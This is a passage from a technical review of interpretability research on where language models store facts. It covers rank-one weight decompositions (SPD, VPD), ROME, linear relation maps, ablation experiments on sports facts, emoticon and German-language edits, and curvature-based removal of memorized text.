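The model is intact at λ = 1. At λ = 0, the neurons no longer distinguish the true statement from the false one, and at λ = −1, they carry the signal of the opposite statement. A later component with a negative γ is a counterweight. Of the 81 later directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

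The test covers one narrow task, and Ahmad and colleagues selected the 81 directions because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The proportion of counterweights may be quite different for other tasks or directions. In their experiments, the final rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the effect they audited, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate for ordinary text. This suggests that the mix of causes varies between settings.

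The two explanations have different consequences for SPD and VPD. Suppose one part supplies "Seattle" and a backup stays idle unless that part is missing. We can safely remove either one, but not both. Unneeded parts must be removable in any combination, so the decomposition has to mark at least one of the two as needed. The minimality loss is the same whichever one it marks, so it could assign the fact to the idle backup. If the backup only partially restores the answer, as in most of the experiments, removing the original part does more damage, which should push training towards marking the original as needed.

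A counterweight causes a different problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one part adds 10 units to the score for "Seattle" and a later part responds by subtracting 7. Removing the first part lowers the score by only 3, because the later part's subtraction disappears too. Removing the later part raises the score by 7. Both removals change the output, so SPD and VPD would tend to mark both parts as needed, even though only the first favours the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues likewise count two parts as causally important if they cancel exactly, so that we can remove both together but not either one alone. This is a reasonable description of what the model uses, but it doesn't tell us which part holds the fact.

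Bushnaq and colleagues also distinguish a subcomponent's causal importance from its activation. The activation is the dot product of the input with the subcomponent's read direction, multiplied by the length of its write direction. A subcomponent can have a large activation on "Space Needle" and still have low importance if later parts of the model suppress its effect, so we would need to know both its activation and its importance to judge what it does.

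### Facts, subjects and relations

An individual fact may have no rank-one part of its own for an edit to identify. In GPT-style models, the down-projection at "le", the last token of "Space Needle", receives no information from the later words "is in the city of". ROME's key therefore represents the Space Needle, and its value contains whatever the layer adds about it, which may include its city, its height and the year it opened. Even if the matrix contained an outer product for this key, it would correspond to a subject and not to a fact triple.

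We could try to divide this outer product by property. If u₁ adds the city, u₂ adds the year, and both use the read direction r, their sum (u₁ + u₂)rᵀ still has rank one. The model needs u₁ when a question about the city follows and u₂ when a question about the year follows. SPD can't distinguish these cases because its importance network receives only the dot product of r with the current input, which is the same in both. VPD's importance network also receives later positions, and VPD's frequency penalty favours splitting a part that serves separate purposes. VPD could therefore, in principle, find separate parts for the city and the year, but ROME's success doesn't show whether it would.

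The relation "is in the city of" may not be a rank-one unit either. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one linear map could take many subjects to their objects. Let s be the hidden state for a subject in a middle layer and o the final state from which the model predicts the object. For each relation, they looked for a matrix A and a vector d such that

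o ≈ As + d.

They estimated A from the derivatives of the model's computation for eight example subjects, then applied the map to new subjects. In GPT-J, the map gave the same answer as the model for more than 60% of subjects in almost half of the 47 relations. It worked well for countries and their capitals. For companies and their chief executives, it matched the model's answer less than 6% of the time, although GPT-J could name the chief executives of dozens of companies.

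Hernandez and colleagues also inverted the map to edit hidden states. To make the model answer "guitar" for the trumpeter Miles Davis, they calculated the change to his representation that the map would turn into a change from "trumpet" to "guitar". These edits worked better as the researchers kept more of the map's singular directions, up to a rank of about 256. Above that rank, small singular values made the inverse noisy and the edits worked less well.

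One such map covers every subject of a relation, so it contains no separate piece for Miles Davis. A rank-one map would also be too simple for most relations. If A = urᵀ, the outputs d + (r·s)u all lie on a single line. It would be hard to arrange dozens of instruments along that line so that each is the top answer for the right musicians. But A summarizes all the computation between the middle layer and the last, so we can't infer from its rank the rank of the parts in any individual weight matrix. Many rank-one parts could combine to produce a high-rank map.

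In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) examined why some relations fit a linear map much better than others. They found a similar spread in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, where the map matched the model's answer for 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They then measured how readily the model associates each answer with its subject when no relation is given, by again taking derivatives, now with the neutral prompt "[subject] is known for", and recording how highly the answer ranked in the result. Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the success of the linear map.

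They infer that success depends largely on what the subject's representation already carries, and less on the relation. The number of possible answers matters too. A linear map does better than expected for the gender of a name, which has only two answers, and worse than expected for a person's father, where almost everyone has a different answer. Some scores are easier to achieve than they seem, because the researchers compare only the first token of each answer. For people's universities, that token was "University" in 54 of 91 cases.

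Rohweder and colleagues also review two theoretical accounts of how a transformer could store facts. In the first, attention and MLP weights both act as associative memories, and a model can store more in one set of weights and less in the other. In the second, the subject's embedding already contains its attributes, and a small MLP selects the one that the relation asks for. Rank-one parts of that MLP would then describe how to select a city or a year, and none would contain "Seattle". Both accounts come from single-layer models, and Rohweder and colleagues suggest that a full-sized model may combine them.

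Recall also draws on several components at once. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, examined how attention heads and MLP layers at the last token of a prompt raise the scores of possible answers. They worked mainly with the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia and a small, handwritten set of facts. For the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", they distinguished four kinds of contribution:

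- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise answers connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads attend to "country" and raise many countries, regardless of the subject.
- Mixed heads attend to both and combine the two effects.
- MLP layers at the last token raise many countries without favouring the correct one.

The model answers "Italy" because all of the contributions support it. Most of them would not give the right answer by themselves, and some don't fit the question. For example, a subject head raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan when the prompt asks which country he is from. Chughtai and colleagues relied mainly on direct effects at the last token, so their results don't rule out that earlier MLP layers look up "Italy" when the model reads "Colosseum". But the results do show that the lookup is only part of recalling the fact.

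Chughtai and colleagues illustrate this kind of addition with a network that tests whether a number is divisible by six. One part adds a point if the number is even, another adds a point if it is divisible by three, and the network subtracts 1.5. For 12, the total is 0.5, so the answer is yes. Removing either part makes the total negative and the answer no. An ablation would correctly identify both parts as necessary, but neither stores the fact that 12 is divisible by six.

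To represent how the model recalls one fact, a decomposition would therefore have to group subcomponents from several matrices, including MLP subcomponents that act at "Colosseum" and attention subcomponents that act at the end of the prompt. VPD's grouping method would miss this connection, because it only considers which subcomponents the model needs at the same position. Many of these subcomponents would also have other uses. The relation heads help with every question about a country, and the MLP subcomponents may help with every question about the Colosseum. A method that assigns each subcomponent to a single group could not give each of these facts its own group.

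## What happens when subcomponents are used to find or change what a model knows?

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) used SPD to look for the weights behind two sports facts in GPT-2 small. Removing one or two rank-one parts from the first MLP layer made the model much less likely to name the right sport, even though recalling a fact involves several attention heads and MLP layers.

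### Two sports facts in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small correctly completes the sentences "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Christensen and Smith trained a decomposition on these two sentences alone and found 96 active subcomponents. Three of them, all in the first MLP layer, were each active in only one of the sentences. Two were active on "obe" (the end of "Kobe") and "Bryant", and one was active on "Woods".

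They then removed the corresponding directions from the original model. If u is a subcomponent's write direction and v its read direction, both scaled to length one, they changed the matrix to

W′ = W − (uᵀWv) uvᵀ.

The number uᵀWv measures how strongly W writes along u when its input is v, and the change reduces it to zero. This differs somewhat from subtracting the subcomponent. In the split of the identity matrix by key, the part for b has the write direction (1, 0) and the read direction (1, −1). Subtracting that part changes the output for b from (1, 0) to (0, 0), but the formula changes it only to (0.5, 0), because the other part also responds along these two directions, with the opposite sign. The experiment is therefore a useful test of a pair of directions in the trained weights, but it may remove more or less than the subcomponent SPD found.

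Each removal mainly affected its own sentence. For Bryant, removing the directions for both names had the largest effect. Christensen and Smith suggest this is because "Kobe" by itself is strongly associated with basketball, whereas "Tiger" is usually not a name. They also tested the edited model on 100 facts written by GPT-5 and found that unrelated facts were largely unaffected. Based on these results, they suggest they may have found where the network "stored" the facts.

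The evidence for storage is weaker than the evidence that the directions matter. If the direction for "Bryant" carried basketball in general, removing it might also affect facts about other basketball players, and most of the 100 facts couldn't reveal that. The paper prints 30 of them, including the location of the Great Wall of China and the author of *Romeo and Juliet*. Three of the 30 are about athletes, none of whom plays basketball or golf. CounterFact's neighbouring subjects provide a harder test.

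The training sentences also don't establish what the directions represent. Both prompt the model for a sport, so nothing in them required the decomposition to separate Woods's sport from his nationality or from the name "Woods" itself. If the direction carries his identity, removing it would stop later layers from retrieving his sport, even if those layers store it. Christensen and Smith report that the model still answers "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, and conclude that they suppressed only the link from athlete to sport. But that prompt doesn't contain "Woods", so a direction that detects the name would not be active. Asking for other facts about Woods would be a better test.

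Ablations in the first MLP layer are especially hard to interpret because every later layer depends on its output. When Christensen and Smith set the whole layer to zero, the probability of "basketball" fell to zero, but they attribute this to breaking the model rather than to removing a fact stored there.

They also ran causal tracing on the two sentences, which pointed to the MLPs in layers 0 to 5. They then zeroed out the layer they consider best for editing the fact and showed that GPT-2 small can still answer "basketball". This shows that the layer isn't necessary for the answer. They take it as proof that the fact isn't stored there, but another layer might hold the fact as well.

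### How many subcomponents one answer needs

Training on two sentences creates another problem. The model needs so few of its weights to process them that SPD can build a new mechanism out of the rest. For example, it could create a few subcomponents in the last layer that write "golf" directly into the residual stream, and then mark most of the real mechanism as unneeded. Christensen and Smith often saw signs of this. To discourage it, they added losses that replace only a random selection of layers with their masked versions. An invented mechanism then can't rely on the layers it needs, and it may clash with the original weights.

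They tested the unneeded subcomponents only with random masks and with masks equal to the predicted importances. Bushnaq and colleagues showed how much this can matter for a different behaviour, closing an angled bracket after "< u , v". In their 67-million-parameter model, a set of 14 subcomponents predicts ">" when all the others are absent, but fails completely when an adversarial search can partly restore the others. With adversarial masks, even a simpler prediction, ">" straight after "< u", needed 162 subcomponents. The 96 subcomponents for the sports facts may therefore be only a small part of what GPT-2 uses.

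The bracket experiment also shows that what a model predicts after an ablation can help identify what was removed. Two of the 14 subcomponents are in MLP down-projections. Removing one of them from the full model lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model then favoured other marks, such as ")". This suggests that the two subcomponents help to choose the type of bracket, while other parts of the model still indicate that something needs closing. The same check could clarify what the sports edit removed. If the edited model named other sports, it would be missing the information about which sport Bryant plays, whereas if it named no sport, the edit would have removed something more general.

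### Rewriting an emoticon

Bushnaq and colleagues also used a subcomponent to change their model's behaviour. They wanted it to continue every emoticon with "o", so that ":" would become the surprised face ":o" instead of ":)". This is difficult because a colon has many other uses, which the edit should not affect.

In the third of the model's four layers, they found six down-projection subcomponents that were active on the first character of emoticons but rarely elsewhere, even on the same characters. They chose one of these and replaced its write direction u. The new direction used e, the direction in the residual stream that most directly raises the score for "o", scaled to length one:

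W′ = W − (u + αe)vᵀ.

This replaces the old subcomponent uvᵀ with −αevᵀ. The minus sign is needed because the input's dot product with v is negative on emoticons. If α is 3 and the dot product is −2, the new subcomponent adds 6e to the residual stream. The paper's captions describe adding the new vector to the old write direction, not replacing it, so it isn't entirely clear which version produced the published results.

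The researchers measured off-target effects as the KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions. They calculated it separately for the 20 tokens on either side of each emoticon and for all tokens in the dataset where the subcomponent was not causally important. For comparison, they trained LoRA changes to the same matrix on either 10 or 947 examples, using a loss that favored predicting "o" and penalized changes to predictions on the surrounding tokens. They varied the strength of this penalty, and the value of α in the manual edit, to compare the methods' off-target effects at a given probability of "o".

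LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed the rest of the dataset more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less than the manual edit did. The manual edit therefore has an advantage only when examples are scarce, and only on text unlike the training examples.

Even this advantage is difficult to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. They also used the chosen subcomponent to define the task, counting an emoticon only if that subcomponent was active on it. The test therefore missed emoticons that only the other five recognize. LoRA benefited from the decomposition too, since they used the subcomponent to select its training examples.

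Goodfire, the company where four of the VPD paper's eight authors work, describes this as editing the model "with no training". The new write direction needed no training, but the researchers had to train the decomposition first. The edit would be most useful if one decomposition could support many such changes. The researchers suggest that the edit might be improved by choosing a write direction that raises the score for "o" but disturbs the layer between the edited matrix and the output as little as possible.

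The edit mainly provides evidence about the read direction, which distinguishes emoticons from other uses of the same characters. It provides little evidence about what the subcomponent originally wrote, because the researchers supplied the new write direction. We also don't know whether the decomposition was necessary to find a good read direction, because the comparison doesn't include ROME or edits through other rank-one parts that respond to emoticons.

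### Removing German with one number

An informal hackathon experiment in August 2026 used the same model and decomposition but kept the directions of the subcomponents fixed. It trained only a number m that multiplies a subcomponent:

uvᵀ → m uvᵀ.

Setting m to 1 leaves the subcomponent unchanged, setting it to 0 removes it, and a negative value reverses what it writes. The goal was to make the model predict German text no better than uniform guessing, a loss of about 10.83, without raising its loss on English by more than about 0.1. Training used a limited number of German tokens and as much English as needed, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the English text.

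The experimenter first trained one of these numbers for each of 16 subcomponents associated with German. This worked better than LoRA with few German tokens, but LoRA overtook it as the number of tokens increased. Both methods also often ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian. The experimenter had meant the penalty to protect everything except German but had mistakenly included only English in it.

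A language model had labelled each subcomponent from text that activated it. Most of the 16 labels referred to foreign languages in general, and only one was specific to German. The subcomponent with that label is in the value matrix of the last attention layer, which determines what information attention copies. The experimenter then trained only that subcomponent's multiplier and got a better result. The middle column below shows how many German tokens each method needed to reach the goal, and the last column shows the unintended damage after training on 2,048 German tokens.

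| What training could change | German tokens needed | Other languages damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of one subcomponent | 4 | Italian |
| Rank-one LoRA in all 24 matrices | 32 | French, Spanish and Italian, sometimes English |
| Rank-four LoRA in all 24 matrices | 32 | The same languages, but less severely |
| Rank-one LoRA in the same value matrix | More than 4, fewer than 32 | French, Spanish and Italian, slightly English |

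The most informative comparison is with LoRA in the same matrix. A rank-one LoRA can add any outer product to the matrix, including (m − 1)uvᵀ, so it could have made the same change as the single multiplier. But nothing in its training data distinguished that change from others that also harm German and spare English. Knowing which matrix to change was therefore not enough to spare French and Spanish, and the useful information was which pair of directions to change within it.

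The figure of four tokens greatly understates how much German text was involved. The data used to train the VPD decomposition already included German, and so did the examples used for labelling. The experimenter also used more German text to choose the learning rate for every method. The result shows how little new data an edit may need once a decomposition exists. It isn't a fair comparison of how much data the two approaches need overall, because LoRA had none of the information in the decomposition.

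The comparison of side effects also depends on the mistake in the penalty, because LoRA might have spared French and Spanish if its training had included them. Editing the subcomponent spared languages the experimenter had forgotten to mention, but this advantage was limited, since the edit damaged Italian. A later look at the text that activates the subcomponent suggested that its label was wrong and that it does not respond only to German.

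The result also doesn't mean that the model's knowledge of German was in this subcomponent. The best solutions made m negative, so the edited subcomponent writes the opposite of what it originally wrote. Other solutions made m very large, which also brought German close to chance but damaged English more. The subcomponent may carry a signal that the text is German, which later weights use to choose German words. Reversing or exaggerating that signal could make the model predict badly even if those weights still contain the German vocabulary. A relearning test like the one Guo and colleagues used for athletes would help show whether the edit removed the knowledge or only suppressed it.

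### Directions that few inputs use

In all of these experiments, researchers chose particular subcomponents, but Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed many rank-one directions at once to see which abilities depend on them. Bushnaq also co-wrote this paper, but its directions come from a simpler calculation than SPD or VPD.

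The calculation uses loss curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. For a weight matrix W, let A be the uncentred covariance of its inputs, which the derivation of ROME called C. Let G be the same quantity for the gradients, which describe how changes in W's output affect the loss. If v_j are the eigenvectors of A and u_i those of G, we can write

W = Σ_ij (u_iᵀWv_j) u_i v_jᵀ.

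The estimated curvature for each pair is λ_i μ_j, where μ_j is the average squared size of the inputs along v_j and λ_i is the average squared size of the gradients along u_i. The curvature is large when inputs often have large components along the read direction v_j and the loss is sensitive to what W writes along the write direction u_i. Merullo and colleagues kept the highest-curvature pairs that together accounted for 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest.

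The calculation only ranks these pairs by their average importance, and they are not meant to be separate mechanisms. There are as many pairs as entries in the matrix, and the model may need many of them on any given input.

Earlier work had associated memorized examples with high curvature, but a direction with high curvature on one memorized example can still have low curvature on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one direction has a curvature of 1 on each of 1,000 examples, while another has a curvature of 100 on a single memorized example and 0 on the others. Their averages are 1 and 0.1, even though the second direction matters a great deal for the memorized example.

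Merullo and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2. They collected passages for which the model, given 64 tokens, could recite the next 48 exactly. They also collected famous quotations, for which the model had to produce the last eight tokens. They then edited the two matrices that feed the MLP's hidden units in each of layers 23 to 25. They compared the results with those of Balanced Subnet, which uses examples of memorized text to learn which individual weights to delete, and with those of deleting the weakest singular directions of the weight matrices. Perplexity, in the last column, measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

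| Method | Passages recited exactly (%) | Quotations recited exactly (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.0 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.6 |
| Lowest curvature removed | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.8 |
| Weakest singular directions removed | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.5 |

Removing low-curvature directions suppressed quotations much better than Balanced Subnet did, although neither method had trained on those quotations. But removing singular directions worked almost as well, so these results don't depend on finding one special set of rank-one parts. Removing low-curvature directions had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter model, where 27.7% of the quotations remained, compared with 39.6% after removing singular directions.

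Merullo and colleagues tested such an edit on an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images. The model could learn these labels only by memorizing them. Before the edit, it gave the memorized label for 81.6% of these images and the true label for 10.5%. Afterwards, it gave the memorized label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. This suggests that the model could still recognize what most of these images showed, but the memorized labels had been outweighing that ability.

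Facts fall somewhere between recitation and general skills. The table shows how the same edit affected OLMo-2 7B on other tasks (scores in per cent):

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general knowledge questions | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| TriviaQA with the relevant article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| PopQA, questions about named entities | 80.7 | 59.8 |
| Relations, such as countries and their capitals | 74.9 | 64.4 |
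| Grade-school mathematics problems | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Logical expressions with true and false | 76.4 | 81.2 |

The two versions of TriviaQA provide the best evidence about facts. The score fell by 13 points when the model had to answer from its weights, but by only four when the prompt contained the answer. The edit therefore mostly damaged recall rather than the ability to understand and answer questions. Much of the knowledge survived, however. The decline in mathematics also shows that the deleted directions contain more than facts. In one problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model but calculated 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. Merullo and colleagues don't know whether such errors occur because the model had memorized its arithmetic or because precise calculation needs specialized directions.

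Accuracy fell most on rarer facts. On Hernandez and colleagues' Relations dataset, it changed by only a few points for countries and their largest cities but fell by 78% of its original value for companies and their chief executives. The ordering by frequency is approximate, because it comes from measurements on an older model with different training data. Some of this pattern follows from the method, because a direction that matters for only a few inputs has low average curvature, so deleting low-curvature directions tends to harm whatever is rare.

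The edit also removes many directions at once, so it can't show whether any one fact has its own rank-one part. It doesn't identify the relevant layers, so Merullo and colleagues chose them by trying different combinations on text they knew the model had memorized. They don't claim that the edit erases memories permanently, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

Their results may also help explain where ROME writes a new fact. ROME's read direction, C⁻¹k, gives extra weight to input directions along which ordinary text varies little. These directions have small μ_j and tend to have low curvature. An edited fact may therefore share its read directions with rare facts learned in training. But ROME uses these directions to avoid interference, so the resemblance would appear even if training had stored the original fact in another way.
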